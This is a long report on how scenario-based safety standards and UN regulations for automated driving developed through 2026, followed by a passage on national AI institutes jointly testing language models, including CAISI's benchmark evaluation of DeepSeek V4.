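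The developer can take the goals from a regulation, from ISO 21448 (the standard on harm that systems cause even when no part has failed) or from a general principle. ISO names three such principles: making risk as low as reasonably practicable, adding very little to the lowest natural death rate, and achieving a positive risk balance. These principles can lead to quite different thresholds for passing.

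A company can also claim to conform to ISO 34502 without meeting every requirement, if it explains why it still achieves the purpose of the ones it missed. This is sensible for a technology that changes quickly, but it makes the claim hard for outsiders to check.

### Motorways only

The first edition of ISO 34502 applies only to motorways and other limited-access roads, which leaves out most places where people walk or cycle and almost everywhere that robotaxis first went into service. JARI points out that ordinary roads need many more scenarios. JAMA's catalogue grows from 24 to 58 scenarios for encounters between vehicles, not counting those that involve pedestrians and cyclists. The SAKURA project has since made extending the standard to ordinary roads one of its aims.

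ISO 34502 also excludes misuse, cybersecurity and the interface between the car and its driver. The interface is a big omission for cars that can hand control back to a person, which include every car approved under Regulation No. 157.

The scenario method accounts for physical limits that all cars of a certain kind share, such as a camera's field of view. A less obvious limitation is that it ignores faults peculiar to one system, such as a machine-learning program that misclassifies certain objects. ISO presents this as an advantage, because regulators and others can then use one analysis of the same roads for different systems. But a list shared by every manufacturer may easily miss a weakness that only one car has, which also worried Bosch's team in PEGASUS. To address this, ISO also requires developers to use ISO 21448, which starts from the system itself.

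### Who led the other standards

Each standard had a lead country, and all but the first also had a deputy:

| Standard | Subject | Lead country (deputy) | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 34501 | Terms | China | October 2022 |
| ISO 34502 | Framework for evaluating safety | Japan (Germany) | November 2022 |
| ISO 34503 | Describing the operational design domain | UK (Japan) | August 2023 |
| ISO 34504 | Categories of scenario | Netherlands (Germany) | February 2024 |
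| ISO 34505 | Evaluating scenarios and generating test cases | China and Germany | June 2025 |

JARI's two accounts differ on which country led the work on ISO 34505. The project report of March 2023 lists China as leader and Germany as deputy, while the article of early 2024 lists Germany as leader and China as deputy. The two countries may have swapped roles in between. The project report describes how Japanese work shaped ISO 34502 but does not trace the other four standards to any national document.

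Germany's standards body, DIN, provides the secretariat for the subcommittee above WG 9. The convenor of WG 9 was probably Chinese. In May 2023 a Chinese expert told GRVA about the group's progress, presenting *Test scenarios of automated driving systems-General status report* (2023) from CATARC, China's main automotive research centre. China, which had little influence on Regulation No. 157, was therefore much more prominent at ISO.

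ISO 34501 is a more important gain for China than it may appear, because the other standards rely on its definitions. Anyone who wants to change what counts as a scenario has to start with those definitions.

ISO 34503 provides a basic classification for describing where and when a system can drive, known as its operational design domain. Companies can use it to specify a product, and trial organisers can use it in a safety case. The standard also includes the idea of a *target operational domain*, the conditions a system could encounter where somebody wants to use it. Nakamura measures coverage by dividing the operational design domain by this target. If a bus operator's route has ten junctions and the system can handle eight of them, junction coverage is 80%.

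ISO 34504, *Scenario categorization* (2024), uses tags to label scenarios. Tags for the road users, their behaviour and the surroundings let an engineer find, for example, every cut-in by a lorry in the rain, even in a database that another company built. JAMA has been working on arranging the tags into a hierarchy, because ISO only lists them.

ISO 34505 covers how to turn a scenario into a test that can be run. A *test case* adds the inputs, procedure, test platform and pass criteria to the scenario. Its final draft, *Scenario evaluation and test case generation* (2025), ranks scenarios by three properties in particular. *Criticality* reflects how dangerous a scenario looks in advance, for example from the expected time to collision and impact speed. *Complexity* reflects how many things can vary, and *exposure* reflects how often the scenario occurs in real traffic.

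Speed and distance are continuous, so the probability of a cut-in at exactly 70 km/h and exactly 17 metres is zero. To estimate exposure, engineers have to calculate the probability of a range of values, and a wider range makes the scenario look more common. Two companies could therefore rank the same cut-in differently unless they use the same ranges.

After a run, the engineers check whether the test matched its specification. For a simulation, they also check whether the result is valid. These checks matter because small differences in timing can turn a dangerous cut-in into a harmless one.

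In March 2023 JARI complained that the early draft of ISO 34505 overlapped with the Japanese-led ISO 34502 and planned to ask for changes. The final draft builds on ISO 34502, and its classification of what makes a scenario complex refers to that standard's optional Annexes A to D.

WG 9 has since started two more projects. One, on how to show that a simulator is good enough, began in June 2024 (DIN, *Qualification of Virtual Test Environments*). The other, on describing scenarios in a restricted form of ordinary language, began that October (DIN, *Controlled Natural Language for Description for ADS Scenarios*).

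### File formats and a company paper

PEGASUS also had an international effect through software. A scenario is much more useful if different simulators can run it, but at the start of the project they often couldn't. IPG Automotive, a simulation company that took part in PEGASUS, described the problem in an account published by the German standards association ASAM. Two suitable formats already existed, OpenDRIVE for roads and OpenSCENARIO for traffic events, but one of IPG's competitors owned the rights to both, and other toolmakers were unwilling to adapt their products to them. OpenDRIVE had also split into several dialects, which made road models hard to share.

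The PEGASUS partners wrote simple scenarios in these formats, loaded them into their own tools and compared how each tool interpreted them. BMW proposed another format, the Open Simulation Interface, for connecting sensor models to a simulator. For the first time, the partners ran the same sensor models in different simulators without adapting the interfaces. This worked for models that start from a list of objects, but not for those that trace individual rays of light or radar. The formats then went to ASAM, where no single toolmaker controlled them.

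A German project promoted the OpenSCENARIO format, which ISO 34502 mentions as a possible format and Japan's SAKURA database now uses for the test scenarios it produces. But when JARI asked carmakers to try sample scenarios from the database, some commercial simulators gave errors when loading them.

Another company route began in 2019 with the paper *Safety First for Automated Driving*, which led to the technical report ISO/TR 4804 and then to the technical specification ISO/TS 5083. A technical report only gives information, while a technical specification can contain requirements but needs less agreement than a full international standard. Both are broader than the 34500 series and cover the design of a safe system as well as its testing. ISO 34502 refers developers to ISO/TR 4804 for overall guidance, and ISO 34505 takes its definition of an "ADS feature" from ISO/TS 5083.

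The file formats probably affect everyday work more than the technical reports do. An engineer can disagree with a report and keep working, but a simulator that can't read the common format can't run other people's scenarios. But a format doesn't determine whether the scenarios are the right ones or whether the car has performed well enough.

### Use in practice

Clear cases of an approval authority relying on the 34500 series are hard to find. GRVA heard about the series in May 2023, when the Japanese expert presented ISO's *Scenario-based safety evaluation framework for automated driving systems* (2023) alongside the Chinese progress report. The expert from the suppliers' association CLEPA stressed the work's importance, but the session report records no decision to use it. BSI, Britain's standards body, adopted ISO 34505 unchanged as the British standard *Scenario evaluation and test case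 generation* (2025). That makes it easier to buy and cite in Britain but doesn't oblige anyone to use it.

Companies have shown some interest in ISO 34502. At a January 2023 workshop, JARI and its American partners discussed Waymo's citation of the standard in its safety evaluations. Waymo's robotaxis were then carrying passengers on city streets, which the standard does not cover, so the company must have found the general approach useful beyond motorways.

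The standards may also affect approvals indirectly. Auditors under Regulation No. 157 must know the predecessor of ISO 21448, and ISO 34502 adds detail to ISO 21448 for the kind of system they audit. A manufacturer that follows ISO 34502 can therefore present its scenarios in a form its auditors will recognise.

Even some of the standard's supporters have found it hard to apply. According to minutes from METI, Inoue, who presented the joint work of SAKURA and two other Japanese projects, said that several problems made the ISO 34502 framework difficult to use in practice. Together, the three projects aimed to create an evaluation process that developers could carry out.

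Cost is another obstacle. Anyone can download a UN regulation for free, but DIN's *Scenario based safety evaluation framework* (2022) lists the final draft of ISO 34502 at 253 euros or more, and DIN's *Scenario evaluation and test case generation* (2025) lists the final draft of ISO 34505 at 202.60 euros or more. These prices are trivial for carmakers but matter to students, campaigners and small authorities, and they would be harder to justify if a law made the standards compulsory. JAMA reduces the problem by publishing its own framework for free in Japanese and English. ISO 34502 also carries a notice that following it may involve a patent, whose holder has promised to license it on reasonable terms.

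The companies that have to pass the tests also have a large say in writing them. JAMA, for example, had seats on SAKURA's advisory panels, although those panels advised the Japanese project and had no vote at ISO. Carmakers and suppliers have most of the data and expertise, so a group without them would probably write worse tests, but they also have an interest in tests their cars can pass. This has a limited effect on pass marks at ISO, because WG 9 left the important numbers blank. A regulator that adopts ISO 34502 still has to decide how many hours *x* stands for and how quickly the careful driver brakes.

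## 2021 to 2026: from a UN test method to a global regulation

VMAD, the UN group that had worked on the critical scenarios for Regulation No. 157, also had the larger job of finding a way to assess any automated driving system on any kind of road. In March 2021 it gave WP.29 the first version of its New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM). Onoda, the group's Japanese co-chair, summarised the method at a conference that month in *IWG on VMAD* (Onoda, 2021). The other two co-chairs came from Canada and the Netherlands.

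NATM consisted of a catalogue of scenarios and five "pillars", or ways of gathering evidence: simulation, track tests, tests on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer, and monitoring of vehicles in service. None was new. PEGASUS had used the first three, Regulation No. 157 already required an audit, and Steininger had said that manufacturers would have to monitor their systems after sale. NATM combined them in one assessment so that authorities would not have to rely on a single kind of evidence.

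The 2021 document was only an outline. It explained how the pillars and scenarios would fit with the safety requirements that a companion group was writing. VMAD divided the remaining work among four subgroups and chose to start with motorway systems, the kind the German and Japanese project teams knew best. WP.29 recommended the document to its other groups as a reference, but no country had to apply it.

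### What each pillar can show

GRVA didn't supply tools for applying NATM. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe how a manufacturer could apply it. Both work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and the EU funded the research.

Simulation is the only pillar that can cover something like the 12,825 possible versions of one motorway cut-in, but its results are only as good as its models of the sensors, the vehicle and the people around it. Op den Camp and de Gelder call validating those models a challenge, so engineers need physical tests to check the simulator. On a track, they can repeat the same cut-in with real tyres and real radar echoes, but they have time for only a small sample of the versions.

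Tests on public roads include events that nobody planned, which can reveal that a simulator has left something out. But testers can't control the traffic or, by Kalra and Paddock's calculations, drive far enough to measure a death rate before the car goes on sale.

Auditors examine the company and its methods. They can discover that nobody analysed a certain hazard or checked a certain test tool, but they can't conclude from good paperwork that the car will brake in time.

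Monitoring covers the cars people use, including later software updates. It could also show whether other drivers cut in more often when an automated car leaves a large gap, as Bosch's engineers had expected in PEGASUS. But it produces evidence only once the public is already sharing the road with the car.

The type of evidence also depends on the wording of the rule, as Op den Camp and de Gelder illustrate with Regulation No. 157. Its minimum following distance is a number, so engineers can list test cases and mark each one pass or fail. Its ban on foreseeable and preventable collisions requires an argument, because someone first has to establish which collisions those are. The regulation also requires the car to aim for stable motion in its lane to avoid confusing other road users, but it has no measure of stability, so the manufacturer can only describe how the car behaves and let the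 authority make spot checks.

### Adding up the risk

Op den Camp and de Gelder also explain how to turn scenario tests into one estimate of risk:

risk = sum over all scenarios of (how often the scenario occurs × chance that it ends in a crash × harm the crash does)

The first factor comes from recordings of traffic and the other two from simulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerously close cut-in happens once every 1,000 kilometres, that the simulated car crashes in one in 10,000 of these, and that one in ten of those crashes injures somebody. This scenario then adds one injury per 100 million kilometres to the total.

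PEGASUS's group on safety levels had given up on a single figure because it couldn't guarantee a complete set of scenarios, and the formula doesn't solve that problem. A scenario missing from the database adds nothing to the sum, so a car looks safer when the database is less complete. Op den Camp and de Gelder want to connect Europe's scenario databases through a common interface so that users can search them as one. The EU project SYNERGIES is developing measures of how well the search results cover a system's operational design domain.

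Even a reliable estimate of risk needs a pass mark, and Op den Camp and de Gelder say they don't discuss how to set one. They point to research in which expert assessors rate human drivers on the road and engineers express competent driving in formulas. So far this research has produced a proof of concept for one task, keeping a distance from the car ahead on a motorway. Extending it to other scenarios and different countries' driving habits would take far more work.

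### Two texts with the same requirements

An informal group on ADS drafted the regulations. Its six co-chairs came from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the UK and the United States, so China now helped to lead the work. Germany had no co-chair of its own, but a German official, Richard Damm, chaired GRVA. The group's secretaries came from the American carmakers' council AAPC, the Japanese standards body JASIC, the carmakers' world association OICA and the engineers' association SAE International. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* traces the draft to a 2022 framework document and a set of guidelines on requirements, assessments and test methods. The group held 11 hybrid and 24 online meetings over two years, its Japanese co-chair told WP.29, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

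On 24 June 2026 governments adopted UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 Agreement and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under the 1998 Agreement. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, by the Canadian lawyers Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), explains that the texts cover both systems that can ask a driver to take over and vehicles that need no driver.

A **safety management system** is the set of procedures a company uses to manage safety from development until long after sale. The draft requires regular internal and external audits, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. Sandhu and colleagues write that the duties extend to suppliers and software developers.

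**Credible test environments.** Manufacturers have to show that their simulators, tracks and road tests are fit for purpose, and know where each becomes unreliable. A separate guidance document, still in draft, will explain how to apply these requirements. GlobalAutoRegs lists several proposals that the European Commission made for the guidance in April 2026. One mentions ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for testing laboratories, as a useful reference but doesn't require accreditation. Another would have manufacturers test with people who resemble the system's real users, not only with engineers.

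The **safety case** is a structured argument that Sidley calls the draft's "center of gravity". A manufacturer might claim that its car handles every cut-in it could reasonably meet on a motorway. The manufacturer would argue that its ranges of speeds and gaps cover real traffic, and support this with recordings, simulator results and the track runs that checked the simulator. The authority can then question each step.

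Coverage is the hardest step to defend. The Commission proposed that manufacturers could assess it by the surroundings, the car's abilities, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, but said that none of these is enough alone. For tests of how the car copes when it can no longer continue normally, the Commission removed a reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size from its proposed guidance. The manufacturer would instead explain its choice and number of scenarios. The Commission still encouraged manufacturers to show their calculations for tests with human participants.

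The authority can ask for demonstrations, audits and further tests. Under the Commission's proposed guidance, assessors may create their own scenarios from the claims in the safety case and set them inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the car is designed for. They may also use simulation. For crashes during testing, SAE International proposed a rule of thumb that the manufacturer must find the root cause and, if the automated system contributed, show that it has dealt with the problem before approval.

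Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. Sandhu and colleagues write that after a vehicle is sold, its manufacturer must report critical events promptly, send a follow-up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the operational design domain. The manufacturer must be able to switch the automated system off remotely. The framework assumes that the software won't keep learning while the car is on the road.

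The driving standard is again a "competent and careful human driver", but it no longer specifies a reaction time or a braking force. According to Sidley, the draft says that the system's behaviour "shall not cause a collision" and that the system must try to reduce the severity of a crash it can't avoid, but sets no quantitative performance requirements. The drafters did set thresholds for reporting, based on what triggers a car's crash recorder.

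### Why the pass marks disappeared

Japan supplied most of the numbers for the first driver model in 2020. In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair told WP.29 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

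The wider scope explains much of the change. Governments and carmakers had spent months arguing over a cut-in formula for cars in slow motorway traffic. The new texts also have to cover robotaxis in city centres and buses on country roads. Nobody had comparable numbers for all the manoeuvres involved, and numbers based on one country's traffic might not suit another's.

The drafters also wanted one set of technical requirements to work under both treaties. Canada's representative told WP.29 in June that the group had followed a "principle of neutrality" between the treaties. A safety case makes this easier, because a manufacturer can write much the same document whether the government examines it before or after the car goes on sale. The drafters replaced "approval authority" with "assessment" in one paragraph of the global technical regulation, because a country where manufacturers certify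 their own cars has no approval authority.

But self-certification can work with precise pass marks. As Sidley notes, American law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. A manufacturer can run a fixed test itself, and the government can buy the car and repeat it. A safety case is much harder to check this way. The 1998 Agreement's consensus rule may matter more, because every number in the draft would have given each government something else to object to.

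Fixed tests can also be hard to adapt when the software's design changes. In October 2026 Japan asked the ADS group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises Japan's concern that engineers can see little of how such a model decides and may struggle to reproduce or explain a failure. A braking threshold can't resolve this concern, and a safety case can't easily do so if it relies on evidence the engineers don't fully understand.

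The change complicates mutual recognition. If Germany approves a car using a fixed test, other countries know what the car did to pass, but if it uses a safety case, they depend on the German assessors' judgement. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities would also apply to those receiving approvals. The British representative replied that they apply only to authorities granting approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

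In an interview carried by CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, Damm insisted that the regulation was "not a compromise on safety". He may be right where the approving authority is careful, because it can now ask for evidence that no fixed test would have required. But a less careful authority can accept a weak argument. The other countries would then have to show that the approved cars break the rules, which will be harder because so few of the rules contain a number.

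### The shared catalogue of scenarios

NATM's catalogue of scenarios could have given authorities a common basis for their judgements. Experts met in Paris in November 2025 to discuss scenarios, and France reported the outcome to GRVA in January. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Scenario-based assessments*, the discussion had originally focused on using a scenario database, but by then the participants were working on a tool for sharing information to help people create scenarios.

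France proposed a new informal group for this. The European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK supported the idea, as did AAPC and OICA. Japan had no concerns about the content but objected to the structure, and the United States suggested giving the work to the ADS group after June. GRVA postponed the decision and agreed to one or two more workshops.

The next workshop covered only how governments and other organisations could exchange information on scenarios, and which information would be useful. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Report of the GRVA workshop on scenarios*, the workshop explicitly excluded creating a catalogue or database, writing scenarios for use in regulation, and developing methods to derive such scenarios. Most of what PEGASUS and SAKURA had done was therefore outside its scope.

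In September 2026 GRVA adopted terms of reference for a Task Force on Exchange of Scenario-Relevant Information. The task force is scheduled to meet for the first time on 17 December, online, and governments and other organisations can present their work on scenarios there. The agenda, available on GlobalAutoRegs, also includes a timeline for 2027.

The workshop's report mentions limited resources but doesn't explain the exclusions. One likely reason is that each manufacturer now chooses its own scenarios and defends the choice, so the regulation can work without an official list. Manufacturers could also easily tune their systems to a short public list, and a long one would need constant updating and data from many countries.

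Without a catalogue, two authorities may test the same car on quite different scenarios. ISO's common vocabulary and the shared file formats help them compare their work, but don't specify which tests to run. The regulation includes a table of behaviours to expect from pedestrians, cyclists and animals. Assessors can use it as a starting point, but they would still have to turn the behaviours into scenarios with ranges and probabilities.

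The UN hasn't entirely dropped the idea of a scenario database. In November 2026 the group responsible for DETA, the UN's database of type approvals, discussed extending it to include scenarios for automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. DETA holds 153,000 approvals from 23 authorities, so it already has users, but somebody would still need to supply and check the scenarios.

### The votes and the two dates

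The texts went to separate votes on 24 June. CTV News reported that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement took part in the first vote and adopted Regulation No. 185 unanimously. For the vote under the 1998 Agreement, the official report on GlobalAutoRegs lists 12 parties in favour: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, Türkiye, the UK and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. CTV's report, from the news agency AFP, gives 13 in favour, but the official list is the better source.

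Accounts of when the rules take effect also differ. Neither treaty brings rules into force after a month, but UN News expected the framework to enter into force in roughly one month, and Sandhu and colleagues described a month as standard practice.

The United Nations notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026, starting a six-month period for objections. Objections from 13 of the 62 parties would stop the regulation. Otherwise, it will enter into force as soon as it is considered adopted. A UN status report of 17 November, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, gives 28 January 2027 as the likely date, and GRVA's secretary had also told AFP to expect January. As of early December 2026, no authority could yet issue an approval under the regulation.

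The global technical regulation has existed since the day of the vote, when WP.29 entered it in the register that the 1998 Agreement requires. But manufacturers do not have to comply with it until a country puts it into national law, and each country sets its own date. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) similarly distinguishes UN Regulations, which bind the EU under international law, from global technical regulations, which can strongly influence the content of EU legislation.

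WP.29 also amended about 90 regulations so that they would work for automated vehicles, including those without a steering wheel or pedals. Regulation No. 157 was among those proposed for amendment, so the older approach, with its formula and two driver models, remains available for cars that drive themselves on motorways.

### The American response

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, asked for public comment on the draft in January 2026, five months before the vote. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) gave the public 30 days to respond and asked whether the requirements were feasible, would improve safety, or conflicted with existing American standards. It also asked how they might affect innovation and what data supported or contradicted them. NHTSA planned to use the answers to inform the US position at the UN and possibly later action at home.

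The United States then voted in favour, although Sidley had thought before the vote that the country would almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. The firm expected the text to have an indirect effect, by shaping what American regulators regard as good evidence and giving companies a benchmark they can use in several markets.

NHTSA has since begun to update its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a year-long consultation, which may be extended. The proposed chapters cover many of the same subjects as the UN texts, including safety management systems, safety cases, new testing methods and data monitoring, but companies will not have to follow the guidance. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand NHTSA's powers over automated vehicles and is intended to replace the different state rules with a federal framework.

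Canada, which also relies on self-certification, seems more likely to make the rules binding. Its transport department consulted on the draft in spring 2026, asking among other things whether Canadian driving conditions pose risks the framework misses. Sandhu and colleagues expect the department to put all or part of the text into new or amended safety standards.

### China's more detailed rule

China moved faster, publishing a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, the same day the UN sent out its notification. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative had told GRVA in January that the national rule was based on the draft global technical regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions to suit China's regulatory system.

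The rules on stopping are an example of the added detail. If a car prompts its user to take over and the user doesn't respond, the Chinese standard, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, says the car must be capable of changing lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights and let the user intervene at any time, and the user can't reactivate the automated system until the car has been restarted. If the car doesn't need a user on standby, the severity of the failure determines whether it stops in a safe area, at the roadside or in its current lane.

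The UN texts use a more general term, a "mitigated risk condition", for the state a car should reach when it can't continue. In October 2026 the UK was still listing open questions about what the term means and what should happen afterwards. The Chinese rule is easier to test because it specifies where the car should stop and in what order to consider the options.

The 1998 Agreement is supposed to work this way, since it lets countries adopt stricter rules than the global ones. But if many countries add their own details, manufacturers will again have to adapt their cars to each market, which the global text was meant to prevent. China also has a large home market and a finished rule that other countries could copy if they want something more definite than a safety case.

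### Guidance and amendments since June

The guidance document explains the regulations to manufacturers and authorities without adding new duties. France had stressed that it was important for applying them consistently. Some governments wanted to finish it early, while others warned in May that changing the timetable could disrupt their national consultations. GRVA reviewed a revised version in September and sent it to WP.29 for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The regulation is due to enter into force about two months before then. GRVA's secretary said in June that a few manufacturers were already "in the starting blocks", so the first approvals may have to rely on a draft.

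WP.29 has extended the ADS group's mandate by three years. At a meeting in Sydney in October 2026, the group considered a long list of proposed changes, many of which would make the texts more precise. The UK found requirements with no matching assessments and vice versa, as well as a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence". It also found references to self-certification in a regulation about type approval, where they don't belong. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council wanted clearer rules for handing control back to a person. Under one of their proposals, a driver would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls and show a suitable response before the car gave up control.

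To address uneven judgement, the European Commission proposed harmonising the audits of safety management systems and the recognition of the resulting certificates, and defining reportable events by objective, measurable criteria. It also suggested a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet at once, a danger that human drivers don't present.

The Commission is also working on indicators that would show a problem before anybody is hurt, such as how often a car gets too close to the one ahead. It tried some of them on SHRP2, the American recordings that Olleja and colleagues had used to test the two driver models. The data contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash has a more dangerous reading than a randomly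 chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, while guessing would score 0.5. However, telling a crash from normal driving is easier than predicting one, and SHRP2 contains only human drivers.

If the Commission's indicators work, numbers could become important again, this time for monitoring cars after approval. The standard of the competent and careful driver may also be defined more precisely, because GlobalAutoRegs lists ways of assessing it among the topics for the next phase. Another topic, raised by the organisation Sentient Futures, is whether the definition of "other road user" should include animals, and some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

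The group plans at least two rounds of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs lists deadlines of January 2028 for interim drafts and January 2029 for the final ones.

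## 2023 to 2025: national AI institutes begin testing models together

Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for testing general-purpose AI models in November 2023, almost eight years after German carmakers began to pool traffic data. They made the announcements at an AI safety summit hosted by Britain, and other countries followed, according to TIME. A year later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) launched in San Francisco with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Unlike WP.29, it can't adopt binding rules. Its members compare methods, and between November 2024 and July 2025 they published the results of three joint testing exercises.

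### What the institutes can and can't demand

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had "Safety" in its name until 2025, is part of the government's science department. In its first two years, UK AISI studied more than 30 advanced systems, including their abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. It often tests models before their release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Its access therefore depends on goodwill and can be lost quickly. In September 2026, for example, the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

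The American institute belongs to NIST, the federal standards agency. In June 2025 the commerce secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems. In 2026 the Trump administration officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", as reported in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

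CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Its listed tasks also include evaluating adversaries' systems, guarding against unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. Japan also had commercial reasons for promoting SAKURA's methods, but CAISI is unusually open about its own.

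The EU AI Office, established in 2024, has more authority than the other five bodies in the table, which are not regulators. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The other five needed little special access for the joint exercises because most of the models were *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them.

| Country | Institute founded | Part in the joint exercises |
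|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Co-led the language tests and repeated those in Japanese |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Helped run the pilot, then led the language tests and the tests on fraud and data leaks |
| Canada | November 2024 | Analysed results in Cantonese and Farsi |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Tried different settings and sizes of model |
| France | January 2025 | Supplied tasks and rewrote the instructions for automated scoring |

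China is not among the ten founding members listed in the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). It took no part in the Network's joint exercises, although the British and American institutes regularly test Chinese models. By contrast, a Chinese official co-chaired the group in Geneva that drafted the ADS regulations, and China led the ISO standard on terminology.

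### One evaluation, step by step

To evaluate a model, an institute decides what it wants to know, chooses tasks, sets up the model and its tools, tries to get the model's best performance, scores the results and estimates their uncertainty. CAISI did this in April 2026 to find out how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI chose nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) covering cyberattacks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model may have seen public tasks and their answers during training, so CAISI included two benchmarks that developers can't easily obtain. PortBench, which CAISI built and hasn't published, tests a model on rewriting programs in a different programming language. The "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen. CAISI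 committed to its overall suite in advance, so it couldn't drop benchmarks whose results it disliked.

CAISI's engineers ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommends. They checked their set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For tasks with many steps, a model needs a *scaffold*, software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. CAISI used a standard scaffold for every model.

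Getting the best performance out of a model is called *elicitation*. CAISI set DeepSeek V4 to its maximum level of reasoning. It gave the model a budget of 1 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), counted by a weighted formula, for hacking and PortBench tasks, and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified, which tests software engineering. CAISI says its scores on that test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffold and budget.

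These are some of the scores, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 |

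DeepSeek V4 roughly matches or beats Opus 4.6 in the top two rows but is 14 to 17 points behind in the bottom three, so the comparison depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

To combine the scores, CAISI adapted a method from school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

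P(model *i* solves task *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

Software finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to the five fields. CAISI then puts ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task where DeepSeek V4 has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

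CAISI gives 95% confidence intervals for these figures but not for the eight-month lag. DeepSeek V4's 800 ± 28 overlaps with the 749 ± 46 of GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, and CAISI calls the two similar. The intervals don't account for the possibility that a different nine benchmarks would have produced different scores. DeepSeek V4's hacking score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and inferred its results on the rest from the formula.

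When UK AISI tested the same model on hacking alone, it found a gap of four to seven months. The institutes measured different things, but a reader who saw only one result would get a noticeably different idea of how close China is depending on which one it was.

CAISI also had an institutional interest in finding an American lead. Committing to the benchmarks in advance is a good answer to the suspicion that this interest shaped the results, and anyone can download the model and repeat the public tests. But outsiders can't repeat PortBench. Vehicle authorities can avoid this problem by keeping only a scenario's exact values secret.

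### Shared software

The scaffold in CAISI's test of a Chinese model came from Inspect, which UK AISI provides as free, open-source software. A user supplies the tasks, the model, any tools the model may use and a scoring rule. Inspect then runs the attempts and keeps a transcript of each. The American agency did not need a committee vote to use the British software. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it too.

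Like the scenario file formats that PEGASUS promoted, Inspect makes one team's tests easier for another team to run. Singapore has its own open-source toolkit, Moonshot, and the Network used both toolkits from the start.

### November 2024: three institutes get three answers

In the Network's pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks, including some that were already too easy to be informative. The aim was to learn about joint testing rather than about the model (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

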